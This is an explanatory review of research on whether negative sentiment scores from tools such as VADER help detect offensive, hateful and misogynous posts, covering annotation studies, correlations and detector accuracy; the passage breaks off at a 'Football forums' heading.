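# Negative sentiment as a signal of offensive, hateful and misogynous language online

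## What sentiment tools and hate-speech detectors measure

Sentiment analysis uses software to judge whether the wording of a text is positive, negative or neutral. According to Mohammad's *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), researchers published the first influential systems around 2002 to sort customer reviews. The method has since spread to tweets, news and political debate. Hate-speech detection uses software to find posts that attack people because of a characteristic such as race, religion or sex. Both tasks assign a label to a short text, and for more than a decade researchers have used sentiment analysis to help detect hate speech, treating a negative score as a clue that a post may be abusive.

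### How a sentiment tool reaches a score

The simplest tools look words up in a list. One widely used example is VADER, a free program for scoring social media posts. Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built its list by gathering over 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations and paying ten people to rate each one from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept the 7,500 or so entries with a non-zero average and reasonable agreement among the raters. "Great" has a weight of 3.1, "good" 1.9 and "horrible" −2.5. A blog post titled *VADER* includes some of the raw ratings, and those for "hate" range from −1 to −4 and average −2.7.

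Rules then adjust the weights for grammar and emphasis. The version in NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language, contains the exact constants, which Hutto, Klein and colleagues give in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*. Slightly simplified, the program works like this:

1. It looks up every word. Words outside the list count as zero.
2. It checks the three words before each listed word. An intensifier such as "very" pushes the weight about 0.29 further from zero, and a softener such as "slightly" pulls it back by as much. A negation such as "not" multiplies the weight by −0.74. If the listed word itself is in capitals and the rest of the text is not, the weight moves 0.733 further from zero.
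3. If the text contains "but", it halves the weights before that word and multiplies those after it by 1.5.
4. It adds everything up and moves the total 0.292 further from zero for each exclamation mark, up to four.
5. It squeezes the total *s* into the range from −1 to +1 with the formula *s* / √(*s*² + 15). The result is the "compound score".

In "At least it isn't a horrible book", the only word in VADER's lexicon is "horrible", and the negation changes its score from −2.5 to +1.85. Dividing by √(1.85² + 15) gives 0.431, which matches the output in VADER's *Python Code Example*. "The book was good" scores 0.440 there, so VADER rates a book that is merely not horrible almost as highly as a good one.

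Researchers must choose cut-offs to turn sentiment scores into labels. Hutto and Gilbert call a text negative at −0.05 or below and positive at +0.05 or above. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025) treats everything between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral, and VADER's *About the Scoring* gives ±0.5, which would make "The book was good" neutral. The share of "negative" posts in a study therefore depends partly on the cut-off its designers chose.

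VADER measures sentiment well. On about 4,000 tweets, its scores correlated at 0.881 with the average judgement of 20 people, close to the 0.888 for a single human rater. But its scores also depend on a text's topic. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) ran VADER on its set of 480 short texts that convey feelings without naming them, made for studying emotion in language models. Words like "death" and "violations" drove the scores, and words like "error" and "block" affected the scores of neutral technical passages.

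A second option is to take a language model that has already learned the patterns of a language from a very large body of text and train it further on examples that people have labelled. For a new text, the model produces one raw number per class. A function called softmax then raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. Raw values of 2, 1 and 0 for negative, neutral and positive become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "negative". These models take context into account, which word lists mostly cannot, but nobody can read off what each word contributed to the result. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) also cites evidence that the length and formality of a text affect the scores. A third option is to ask a general-purpose chatbot to classify the text.

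Most current hate-speech detectors are the same kind of model as trained sentiment classifiers. They learn whatever their annotators marked as hateful rather than negative.

### Emotion and stance

Emotion categories are more specific than polarity. Anger, disgust, fear and sadness all count as negative, so a eulogy and a threat can receive the same sentiment score although they have little else in common. Some trained tools therefore label specific emotions. For example, *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) used VADER for polarity and a separate model to classify text as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. It can also be unclear whose feeling a score describes. Mohammad gives the example of a speaker who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is terrible, but the speaker may be a newsreader who is not expressing any feeling, so a tool's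 designer has to decide in advance whether to count such a sentence as negative or neutral.

Stance is whether the author is for or against a person, group or claim, whatever the tone. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) gives the example "I'm glad that Donald Trump lost the election", which is positive in sentiment but negative in stance towards Trump. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) points out that a message of grief over civilian deaths is negative in sentiment, but the sentiment does not reveal which side the writer supports.

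*Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) examines how often stance and sentiment diverge, using more than 4,000 tweets on five topics that annotators labelled for both. In the training tweets on the feminist movement, 77% used negative language, while 49% were against the movement and 32% in favour. Since only 23% of the tweets were not negative, at least 9% must have supported the movement in negative language, as a tweet expressing anger about harassment would. That is more than a quarter of the supportive tweets.

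The same team then tested how well sentiment could predict stance under ideal conditions. They used human sentiment labels to avoid errors from automatic tools, and for each topic they chose the mapping from sentiment to stance that worked best. This gave an average F1 score (where 100 is perfect) of 53 across topics. Always guessing the most common stance scored 40, and a simple classifier trained on the words of the tweets scored 58. Sentiment therefore helps predict stance, but it misses a good deal even when the sentiment labels are correct.

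### Offensive, toxic, hateful, misogynous

The vocabulary of abuse is less settled than that of sentiment. The meanings below are common ones; the examples are invented and deliberately mild.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Insulting, profane or rude wording, whether or not it attacks a group | "That referee is a damn idiot." |
| Toxicity | A broad label in moderation datasets for rude, insulting, threatening or hateful comments | "Shut up, nobody asked you." |
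| Hate speech | Language that attacks or demeans people because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sex | "Muslims do not belong here." |
| Misogynous language | Language that expresses hostility or contempt towards women, or seeks to keep them subordinate | "Women have no business running a company." |
| Implicit abuse | Abuse without insults, slurs or other openly hostile words | "This street was safe until those people moved in." |
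| Counter-speech | A reply that opposes hate speech, often by quoting or condemning it | "Calling migrants vermin is disgusting." |

Incivility is a rude or dismissive tone, while intolerance is content that attacks people's rights, identity or place in society, whatever its tone. Writers on sexism make a similar distinction between hostile sexism, which is openly antagonistic, and benevolent sexism, which praises or protects women in ways that assign them a restricted role.

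Definitions of hate speech vary widely between studies. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, call it a contested concept because laws differ by country, platforms write vague rules that leave them discretion, and academics tailor definitions to their projects. Researchers disagree, for instance, on whether only minorities can be its targets. According to *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025), one dataset uses "hate speech" only for threats and incitement and labels humiliation and discrimination "offensive language", while others call all of it hate speech. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) notes that few computer-science papers mention which definition they use.

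Toxicity has the same problem. According to *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), the best-known definition, used by Google's Perspective moderation tool, covers rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that risk driving people out of a discussion. This definition mostly concerns how something is said. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025), a study of the social network Parler, used a toxicity classifier that scores posts from 0 to 1. The classifier gave 0.84 to a post calling someone a liar with a crude abbreviation, and 0.51 to "Catch them and throw them all in prison". The study measured hate speech separately, with a list of slurs.

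These choices affect how closely abuse can track sentiment. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, gives language models instructions that describe neutral text as free of any bad language, which builds a link with negative wording into the label. *SMARTER* (2025), however, collects definitions from earlier datasets, including one which states that particular words do not make a text hateful and that the annotator has to consider the context. A study that uses the first kind of label will tend to find a stronger link with sentiment than one that uses the second, even on the same posts.

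In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) built a dataset that separates hate speech from other offensive language. They used a crowd-sourced list of hate terms to find Twitter users whose tweets contained them, then drew a random sample of about 25,000 such tweets. At least three paid workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. Their instructions stated that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hateful. Of the 24,802 tweets that received a majority label, 76% were labelled offensive but not hate speech, and 5% were labelled hate speech.

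A system that merged the two classes would have reported about sixteen times as much hate as the workers saw. Much of the excess was rap lyrics and everyday banter. The error matters because some countries punish hate speech with fines or prison, and calling someone a hate speaker is a serious accusation in any country.

The workers also tended to label racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist terms as merely offensive, and Davidson and colleagues warn that such social biases pass into the algorithms. A detector trained on these labels will rate contempt for women as milder than racism or homophobia. The 5% figure also doesn't represent Twitter as a whole, because every tweet in the sample contained a listed term and abuse in clean language was unlikely to be included.

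### Why negativity looked like a useful clue

Schmidt and Wiegand (2017), in *A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing*, explain why early systems used sentiment to detect hate speech. Hate speech expresses a negative opinion of its target, so it is "safe to assume" that a hateful message usually carries negative sentiment, and recognising negativity should help a program find it. Some of the systems they review worked in stages, with one classifier picking out negative texts and a second looking for hate among them. Others gave a single classifier the number of positive, negative and neutral words in a comment, along with other features. A third group measured how strongly negative a text was, in the hope that hateful texts would be among the most negative.

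A staged system cannot recover a hateful post that its first stage misclassifies as positive, whereas a single classifier can use other evidence to outweigh a misleading word count. Both designs rely on the claim that most hateful posts are negative. Even if that is true, most negative posts may not be hateful, and there may be too many hateful posts that aren't negative to ignore.

Four invented sentences cover the possible combinations. The scores use VADER's rules and a list of two words, "hate" (−2.7) and "great" (3.1).

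| | Negative wording | Positive wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile to a group** | "I hate immigrants." (−0.57) | "It would be great if women gave up voting." (+0.62) |
| **Not hostile** | "I really hate Mondays!" (−0.65) | "The new coach is great." (+0.62) |

"I hate immigrants" totals −2.7, so its score is −2.7 / √(7.29 + 15) = −0.57. In the sentence about Mondays, "really" lowers the total from −2.7 to −2.993 and the exclamation mark lowers it to −3.285, for a score of −0.65. "Great" is the only listed word in each of the positive sentences, so each totals 3.1 and scores 0.62.

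A staged system would discard the remark about voting and pass the one about Mondays to the next stage. A stricter cut-off of −0.6, which keeps only strongly negative posts, makes the results worse because it drops the attack on immigrants but not the complaint about Mondays. A better sentiment tool would fix some of these errors, and some readers would call the voting sentence negative despite its wording. But any accurate tool would still rate "I really hate Mondays!" as negative. Whether sentiment is useful in practice depends on how many real posts fall into each of the four cells.

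### Correlation, effect size, precision and recall

Suppose a collection holds 100 posts, 10 of them abusive (a base rate of 10%), and a tool flags every post with negative sentiment.

| | Negative, so flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 32 | 58 | 90 |

Correlation measures how closely two things move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1. For this table it is (8 × 58 − 32 × 2) / √(10 × 90 × 40 × 60), or about 0.27, which researchers call weak to moderate.

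An effect size measures how far apart two groups are. The usual one, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, within a group. If the abusive posts average −0.5 on the sentiment scale and the harmless ones +0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, *d* is 1.2. By convention, anything above 0.8 is large.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are abusive, here 8 of 40, or 0.20. Recall is the share of abusive posts that the tool flags, here 8 of 10, or 0.80. The 32 harmless posts it flagged are false positives, and the 2 abusive posts it missed are false negatives. So even when the effect size is large, four out of five flagged posts can be harmless, because harmless posts are so much more numerous. With 50 abusive and 50 harmless posts and the same error rates, precision would be about 0.69.

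F1 combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum, and is low if either is low. Here it is 0.32 for the abusive class and 0.77 for the harmless class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average over the classes, 0.55 here, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Accuracy is 66%, lower than the 90% a tool would score by flagging nothing.

Davidson and colleagues trained their own classifier on word sequences, grammatical patterns, readability and sentiment scores from VADER's word list. Its overall F1 was 0.90, but that figure mostly reflects its performance on offensive tweets, which made up three quarters of the data. For hate speech alone, precision was 0.44 and recall 0.61, an F1 of about 0.51. Tweets with positive sentiment were more likely to be classified as "neither", and the hateful tweets wrongly put in that class tended to contain no slurs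 or curse words. In one of them, the user wrote that anyone who is not an Anglo-Saxon Protestant has no right to be alive in the United States.

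## Tone and content: the theory and the annotation studies that test it

Communication researchers treat a comment's tone and content as separate things that can vary independently, which explains why a classifier that relies on insulting words misses a calmly worded attack. Coe, Kenski and Rains studied tone in *Online and Uncivil?* (2014), defining incivility as features of a discussion that convey an "unnecessarily disrespectful tone" towards the forum, its participants or its topics. According to the University of Utah's *Are You Guilty of Posting Rude Comments to Online News Sites?* (2014), they analysed more than 6,400 comments on the website of a Tucson newspaper and found incivility in more than one in five, most often name-calling. Uncivil commenters were no less likely than civil ones to back their claims with evidence.

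Rossini (2022), in *Beyond Incivility*, distinguishes incivility, or rudeness, from intolerance. A comment is uncivil if removing its vulgar words or name-calling would make it civil without changing its substance. Intolerance remains after such edits because it is part of the substance. Intolerant content demeans or silences people for who they are, denies them rights or encourages violence against them. One of her examples is the claim that people on welfare should not be allowed to vote. She treats hate speech as a subtype of intolerance, since many discriminatory claims express no hatred. She also makes the distinction for a political reason, which is that people in power have often called protest movements uncivil to discredit them.

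Sentiment scores mostly reflect tone, so a complaint about a situation or a report of a terrible event scores as negative, and a politely worded attack can score as positive. Fierce political disagreement also causes errors. Someone who calls the finance minister a liar and her budget disgraceful is hostile to her over her conduct in office, but isn't attacking a group.

Incivility and negative sentiment are different measures. A sneering joke can use cheerful words, and a eulogy can be negative but civil. The annotation studies in this section labelled incivility rather than polarity, so they provide only indirect evidence about sentiment. Incivility requires disrespect, whereas negative wording can also express grief or complaint, so if incivility is a poor guide to attacks on groups, negative sentiment is unlikely to be a better one.

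### Rude and intolerant comments in Brazil

Rossini tested her distinction on reader comments about 157 political news stories that UOL, Brazil's largest online news portal, shared on Facebook in 2015. She sampled 12,330 comments from Facebook and the news sites, and two coders marked incivility and intolerance as independent categories. They found 37.8% of the comments uncivil and 7.8% intolerant. Only 10.8% of the uncivil comments were also intolerant, and 48% of the intolerant comments were civil.

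By these figures, flagging every uncivil comment would have detected intolerance with a precision of 0.11 and a recall of 0.52. Flagging the same number of comments at random would have given a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.38. The correlation between the incivility and intolerance labels is only about 0.09.

Incivility and intolerance also appeared in different kinds of conversation. The odds of incivility were about 30% higher where commenters disagreed, and people who gave reasons for their opinions had 61% higher odds of being rude. Intolerant comments had 21% lower odds of including reasons, and they clustered under stories about minorities, where rudeness was no more common than elsewhere. Disagreement had no significant relation to intolerance in Rossini's statistical model, so her data give weaker support to her further conclusion that intolerance thrives in like-minded threads.

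Moderation may have distorted the overlap. The news sites removed comments that broke their rules, and intolerance was 43% more likely on Facebook, where the publisher did not moderate systematically. If moderators or word filters deleted the crudest attacks first, the remaining attacks look politer than what people wrote. The distortion is probably limited, because about 70% of the comments under these stories were on Facebook.

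A more basic objection is that tone is not a property of a text. *Incivility Does Not Exist* starts from the idea that incivility exists only in how people perceive speech. Judgements of content also depend on the reader. Political Science Now's *How Gender Alters the Costs of Political Toxicity* describes an experiment in which Eady and Rasmussen asked people why someone had sent a toxic message to a politician. Respondents were far more likely to blame prejudice when the target was a woman, and more often attributed equivalent attacks on men to policy differences. If readers differ this much, the distinction between tone and content is useful to a detection system only when trained annotators can apply it consistently.

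### Memes labelled for both tone and content

Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, tried this on memes, which combine a picture with a short text. They started from Hateful Memes, a collection of about 10,000 memes widely used to test detectors. Each meme has a single label, hateful or not. The collection's makers defined hate as a direct or indirect attack on people over characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. They also included "benign confounders", memes that can't be classified from the picture or the text alone.

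Herrmann and colleagues had two experts and one trained non-expert label a random sample of 2,030 memes, and used the majority label. Each meme was labelled separately for incivility (vulgarity, personal attacks, or slurs on the credibility of groups and institutions) and for intolerance (nine types, including racism, religious intolerance and violent threats). The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the experts was 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance, but between either expert and the non-expert it was only 0.37 to 0.42. So specialists can tell tone from content fairly reliably, but a platform that relies on briefly trained annotators should expect very noisy labels.

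The two labels often coincided, though 13% of the memes were uncivil but tolerant and 6% were civil but intolerant. Herrmann and colleagues then compared these labels with the benchmark's original "hateful" label. Treating every intolerant meme as hateful matched the original label for 89% of memes, with a correlation of 0.76, while treating every uncivil meme as hateful matched it for 80%, with a correlation of 0.59. Requiring both intolerance and incivility matched it for 88%, and accepting either one matched it for 81%. Labelling nothing as hateful would have matched it for 65%, since 35% of the sample was hateful.

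The match rates also give estimates of how often memes of each kind were labelled hateful. Changing the rule from "intolerant" to "intolerant and uncivil" alters the verdict only on the civil, intolerant memes. The match rate falls by about one point, so slightly more than half of those memes must have been labelled hateful. Changing the rule from "intolerant" to "either" alters the verdict only on the uncivil, tolerant memes, and the eight-point fall means that about a fifth of them were labelled hateful. The same method gives the other two rows. All four estimates are approximate because the published rates are rounded.

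| Kind of meme | Share of sample | Labelled hateful in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and tolerant | 50% | about 4% |
| Uncivil but tolerant | 13% | about 20% |
| Civil but intolerant | 6% | about 55% |
| Uncivil and intolerant | 31% | about 87% |

Content matters more than tone here. Among rude memes, the share labelled hateful rises from about 20% when the content is tolerant to 87% when it is intolerant. But tone also has some effect, since rudeness raises that share among both tolerant and intolerant memes. Herrmann and colleagues' regression shows that vulgarity and personal attacks moderately raise the odds of a hateful label, so their claim that incivility does not independently drive the label is a little too strong.

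Some kinds of rudeness and intolerance were labelled hateful in the benchmark more often than others. The label was applied to 60% of vulgar memes and 91% of memes with personal attacks. Racism, religious intolerance and intolerance over gender or sexuality were each labelled hateful more than 90% of the time. Only 35% of memes with political intolerance, which covers attempts to delegitimise opposing views or calls to eliminate political actors, were labelled hateful. That is also the rate for the whole sample, so the correlation between political intolerance and the hateful label is zero. This is because the benchmark's definition of hate lists protected characteristics, and political opinion is not among them.

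The team also tested three models that process images and text together. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a commercial model from 2025, only instructions. They trained two smaller open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, further on the labelled memes.

| Model | Label it had to predict | Harmless memes wrongly flagged | Harmful memes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Hateful | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | Intolerant | 21% | 16% |
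| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful | 1% | 75% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant | 9% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful | 4% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant | 9% | 36% |

The open models missed most hateful memes when trained on the single label. Training them on separate labels for tone and content cut the misses considerably but caused more false alarms. Training on all three labels together gave the best test scores, with Qwen2.5-VL reaching 82% accuracy on hatefulness against GPT-5.1's 80%. This last gain looks unreliable. When the team repeated Qwen's training five times, its average accuracy on a separate set of memes was 65% with the single label and 68% with all three, and individual runs varied by far more than that difference.

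Models trained only on the hateful label were also worse at recognising incivility than models trained with incivility labels, with 70% to 74% accuracy against 77% to 78%. Training a model to detect hate therefore does not fully teach it to recognise tone. Separate labels have a similar benefit for text. Herrmann and colleagues report that Bianchi and colleagues labelled a large set of American and British tweets about immigration for incivility and intolerance in *It's Not Just Hate* (2022), and that models trained on those labels outperformed models trained on coarser ones.

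### How much rudeness and hatefulness overlap

The same meme data offer some support for using tone as a signal. Of the intolerant memes, 84% were also uncivil, and 70% of the uncivil memes were intolerant. At those rates, a filter that flagged uncivil memes would be very useful for finding intolerant ones. The results for the Brazilian comments are much less favourable.

| | Memes | Brazilian comments |
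|---|---|---|
| Share intolerant (base rate) | 37% | 7.8% |
| Share uncivil | 44% | 37.8% |
| Uncivil items that are intolerant (precision) | 70% | 11% |
| Intolerant items that are uncivil (recall) | 84% | 52% |
| Correlation between the two labels | 0.61 | 0.09 |

Most of the fall in precision comes from the lower base rate of intolerance. If tolerant and intolerant items were uncivil as often as they were in the memes, but only 7.8% of items were intolerant, precision would fall from 70% to about 26%. The rest of the drop, to 11%, arises because tolerant comments were uncivil more often than tolerant memes (about 37% against 21%), while intolerant comments were uncivil less often than intolerant memes.

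The meme collection is weak evidence of how often tone and content coincide on a real platform, because its makers designed it to challenge detectors, made more than a third of it hateful and included deliberately misleading items. Herrmann and colleagues warn that it may not reflect the memes people post. Part of the overlap comes from their definitions, because demeaning a demographic group can count both as a personal attack (incivility) and as intolerance. The Brazilian sample is closer to ordinary use, but it covers one country, one year and one topic, contains no images and uses a different codebook. The labels differ in both studies, but how much depends heavily on the collection. Correlations between sentiment scores and abuse labels also vary across other collections.

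Neither study isolates the effect of tone on readers of an attack. Rossini, Vaccari and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to do so in *Understanding Perceptions and Effects of Online Intolerance*. They planned to show mock posts to 2,000 people in each of four countries, varying the target (women or LGBT people), the tone, and whether the post discriminates, expresses hate or threatens. They predicted that readers would judge a rude version more harshly than a civil one. If so, user reports would have the same bias towards tone, and users would report polite discrimination less often than they should.

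### Political hostility counted as hate

A tone-based signal produces many of its false positives in political argument. *More Than Just Shouting* (Rossini, 2021) found that much of the vitriol in comments on Facebook and news sites targeted politicians and came with reasons for the opinion. A detector that flags angry language would flag these comments along with attacks on minorities.

Researchers often report the share of posts that a general hostility or toxicity detector flags as if it were a rate of hate speech. Ferrara (2026), in *Manufactured Divisiveness*, measured how large the resulting error can be. He examined 25 million tweets from 8,275 accounts in seven influence campaigns that Twitter's archive attributes to governments, using a language model to look for hostile or divisive attacks on any out-group, including political ones. The model judged 40,464 pairs of a tweet and a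 possible target under two differently worded prompts, and he kept only the 5,457 cases that both prompts flagged. On a random sample of 100 items, this detector agreed with a human annotator at a kappa of 0.82.

He then sorted the flagged cases by a fixed rule based mainly on the target. Attacks on people over religion, ethnicity, nationality, immigration, gender or sexuality counted as identity hate (50.1% of cases), attacks on parties, ideologies and politicians as partisan (30.4%), and attacks on states and their foreign policy as geopolitical (19.5%). Calling all the flagged cases hate would therefore have overstated it about twofold. Ferrara moved the boundary of identity hate as far as he thought defensible in both directions, and the overstatement stayed between 1.5 and 2.2 times. Under a stricter definition that also required dehumanising language or incitement, only 18.7% of the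 flagged cases qualified as identity hate.

The error varied widely between campaigns. In one campaign attributed to Venezuela, 94% of the flagged content was partisan and 4% was identity hate. In one attributed to Russia, 68% was identity hate. A single hate rate would have made the first campaign look like the second.

Sentiment could hardly have separated the three categories. The flagged tweets were strongly negative overall, scoring 23 on a tone scale from 0 to 100, where scores below 50 are negative. Ferrara did not publish separate tone scores for each category, but he compared the campaigns using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). The campaigns differed substantially in whom they attacked (0.51) and very little in how intensely they attacked (0.09). A detector has to identify the target to distinguish partisan anger from hatred of a group.

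People also find the boundary hard to judge. Ferrara gave three experts 102 borderline items, and their pairwise kappas were only 0.37 to 0.50. The best of nineteen language models reached 0.60 against the experts' majority view. His sorting rule agreed with one expert at 0.52 on a separate sample, so individual cases near the boundary are uncertain, though the overall proportions are reasonably reliable. The rule may also undercount hate, because partisan attacks can carry coded references to race or religion. Government propaganda is an unusual source, so the ratio would differ on other platforms, but the error should run in the same direction wherever a broad hostility detector is used to measure hate.

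Partisan attacks can still do harm even when they are excluded from hate speech. Herrmann and colleagues counted calls to eliminate political opponents as intolerance, while Ferrara's rule excludes attacks on a party from hate. A platform worried about political intimidation would want to find both, but it would need a label for each, because neither a hate label nor a sentiment score will distinguish a threat to an opponent from an angry argument about tax.

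### Partisan news and political positions

Partisan content is often not negative. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* covers 87,617 messages from sixteen openly partisan channels, eight pro-Israel and eight pro-Palestine. A sentiment model trained on tweets rated about 64% of them neutral, 32% negative and 3.5% positive. Many of the neutral messages were event reports, official statements and military updates. The negative messages were mainly about casualties, humanitarian conditions and escalation.

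The scores also depended on which side had suffered. The researchers used a trained model to sort messages by stance, then selected those containing words about death. Of these, 62% of pro-Palestine messages and 45% of pro-Israel messages were negative. They suggest that the pro-Israel channels more often reported the results of their own side's operations, while the pro-Palestine channels more often described their own side's losses. The pattern reversed after Iran's missile attack on Israel in October 2024. Over the following week, the negative share rose from 30% to 45% in pro-Israel messages and fell from 31% to 22% in pro-Palestine ones.

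A moderator who treated negative scores as a warning sign would have flagged whichever community was reporting deaths among its own members. The study has no hate-speech labels, so it cannot show how many of the negative or neutral messages were abusive. Nobody checked the sentiment model against human judgements of these messages, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the differences.

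Messages that took a side were more negative than those that did not, whichever of three methods the researchers used to identify stance. Sentiment is therefore somewhat useful for telling whether a message is partisan. It is much less useful for telling which side the message takes, since both sides use negative language about different events. Mohammad and colleagues found a similar result in their stance-labelled tweets.

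Vocabulary alone can mislead in the same way. One message in the Telegram study blamed the United Nations and Hamas for aid left at a crossing into Gaza, and concluded that the humanitarian crisis was manufactured. A human annotator labelled the message pro-Israel, but a method based on lists of partisan keywords labelled it pro-Palestine because it contained "Gaza" and words about a crisis. On 736 hand-labelled messages, the keyword method reached a macro-F1 of 0.61, and a general language model with no training on the topic reached 0.64. A model trained on the labelled messages reached 0.72 on messages held back from its training, because it could learn how these channels express a position, including in messages that read like plain reports.

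## How strongly sentiment and abuse correlate in collections of posts

Rossini's coders and Herrmann's annotators judged tone by reading. Most researchers instead run a sentiment tool over a large collection of posts, which takes less work, and compare its scores with labels for abuse. The correlations they find range from moderate to almost zero, depending on the posts, the tool and the source of the labels.

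### Toxic comments on Reddit and Wikipedia

Users can get past a word filter by misspelling a banned word. In *Subversive Toxicity Detection using Sentiment Information*, Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury (2019) reasoned that the negative tone of a whole message would be harder to disguise, so they measured how closely tone and toxicity correlate.

The researchers first needed a sentiment tool that worked on short comments, so they compared six existing word lists: SentiWordNet, Afinn, Bing Liu's list, General Inquirer, Subjectivity Clues and NRC. The lists differ greatly in size, have only 394 words in common and often rate the same word differently. "Joke", for example, is positive in four of them and negative in two.

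Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury tested sentiment word lists on 2,465 comments on Yahoo news stories, which trained editors had rated from clearly negative to clearly positive. They kept only comments without sarcasm on which all the editors agreed, so these were easy cases. Three lists still did badly. Subjectivity Clues scored the negative comments as more positive on average than the positive ones, and General Inquirer and NRC also leaned towards positive scores. SentiWordNet, Afinn and Bing Liu's list could pick out negative comments, and averaging the three worked better than any one alone. Even so, when they drew the scores of negative and positive comments as two bell curves, the curves shared 63% of their area.

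Most of the remaining errors came from missing insults. None of the lists contained "nut job" or "fruitcake", so the tool could not detect negative sentiment in comments that used them. "Gay", often used as an insult online, counted as a positive word because of its meaning in formal English, so some homophobic comments came out as positive. The lists were designed for reviews and editorials, where such insults rarely appear.

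Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury then scored three much larger collections and correlated the results with toxicity ratings.

| Collection | Source of the toxicity rating | Correlation with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, over 880,000 comments | Community Sift, a commercial moderation program that assigns risk levels using more than a million word patterns | −0.24 |
| Wikipedia, over 100,000 comments from editors' discussion pages | The share of about ten crowd workers who marked the comment as toxic | −0.38 |
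| Kaggle, about 160,000 comments from the same kind of page, published for a machine-learning competition | The number of labels, out of six such as "insult" and "threat", that annotators applied | −0.32 |

The correlations are negative, so toxicity rises as sentiment falls. The weaker Reddit figure may reflect noisy labels, since Community Sift rates any mention of sexual body parts as risky, even in a friendly message. The Wikipedia and Kaggle collections both come from Wikipedia discussions, so their results are not independent.

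Handling negation weakened the correlations to −0.20, −0.35 and −0.29. This is odd, because "not good" is less positive than "good". The likely cause is that the program reversed the scores of the five words after every negation. In a separate test, this rule identified exactly the right words in only 9% of sentences.

### What a correlation of −0.32 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The square of −0.32 is 0.10, so sentiment accounts for about 10% of the variation in toxicity among the Kaggle comments. The share is about 6% for Reddit and about 15% for the Wikipedia collection.

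A tenth of the variance is more useful than it sounds, though still not enough to moderate with. Suppose that 10% of comments are toxic, as in the Kaggle collection, and that the scores of toxic and harmless comments form two bell curves of equal width. Cohen's *d* is then

*d* = *r* / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²)),

where *r* is the size of the correlation and *p* the share of toxic comments. With 0.32 and 0.10, *d* is about 1.1, a large effect. If someone picked one toxic and one harmless comment at random, the toxic one would be the more negative about 79% of the time.

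If a moderator flagged the most negative tenth of all comments, they would catch a little over a third of the toxic ones, compared with a tenth if they flagged the same number at random. Nearly two thirds of the flagged comments would not be toxic.

### Sentiment and masked insults

Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury also tested whether sentiment improves a detector that already uses the words in a comment. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. For each word, the network received 300 numbers representing its meaning, 60 representing its characters, and three sentiment scores, one from each of the better lists. For comparison, they trained the same network with the sentiment scores set to zero.

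To imitate users who evade filters, they then replaced 191 common toxic words with harmless lookalikes, such as "kilt" for "kill". They made these replacements only in the test comments, so the network had not been trained on them. The replacements affected 82% of the toxic Kaggle comments, 65% of those from Wikipedia and 71% of those from Reddit.

| Test comments | Accuracy without sentiment | Accuracy with sentiment |
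|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 93.2% | 93.7% |
| Kaggle, toxic words masked | 77.2% | 80.1% |
| Wikipedia | 88.1% | 88.5% |
| Wikipedia, toxic words masked | 81.4% | 82.0% |
| Reddit | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Reddit, toxic words masked | 87.1% | 88.0% |

On clean text, sentiment scores added at most half a point, and on Reddit the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The network could already recognize the insults, so the scores added little information. When the insults were disguised, the gains were larger, reaching 2.9 points on Kaggle, where the share of toxic comments the network detected rose from 58.8% to 65.6%. For example, when "sucks" was changed to "socks" in "The bot sucks. No skills. Shut it down.", the network missed the comment unless it had the sentiment scores, which still reflected the other negative words.

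The small gain on clean Kaggle comments depends on the test set being artificially balanced. With sentiment, the network caught 95.2% of toxic comments instead of 93.0%, but its precision fell from 93.1% to 92.1%, which works out to wrongly flagging about 8.2% of harmless comments instead of 6.9%. In the original collection, where nine comments in ten are harmless, the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra catches, lowering accuracy from about 93.1% to 92.2%. The gain on masked Kaggle comments doesn't have this problem, because precision and recall both rose.

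Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury limited their claim to insults, bullying, vulgarity and hate speech. They expected positive language in fraud and sexual grooming, where the aim is to win the victim's trust.

### Football forums

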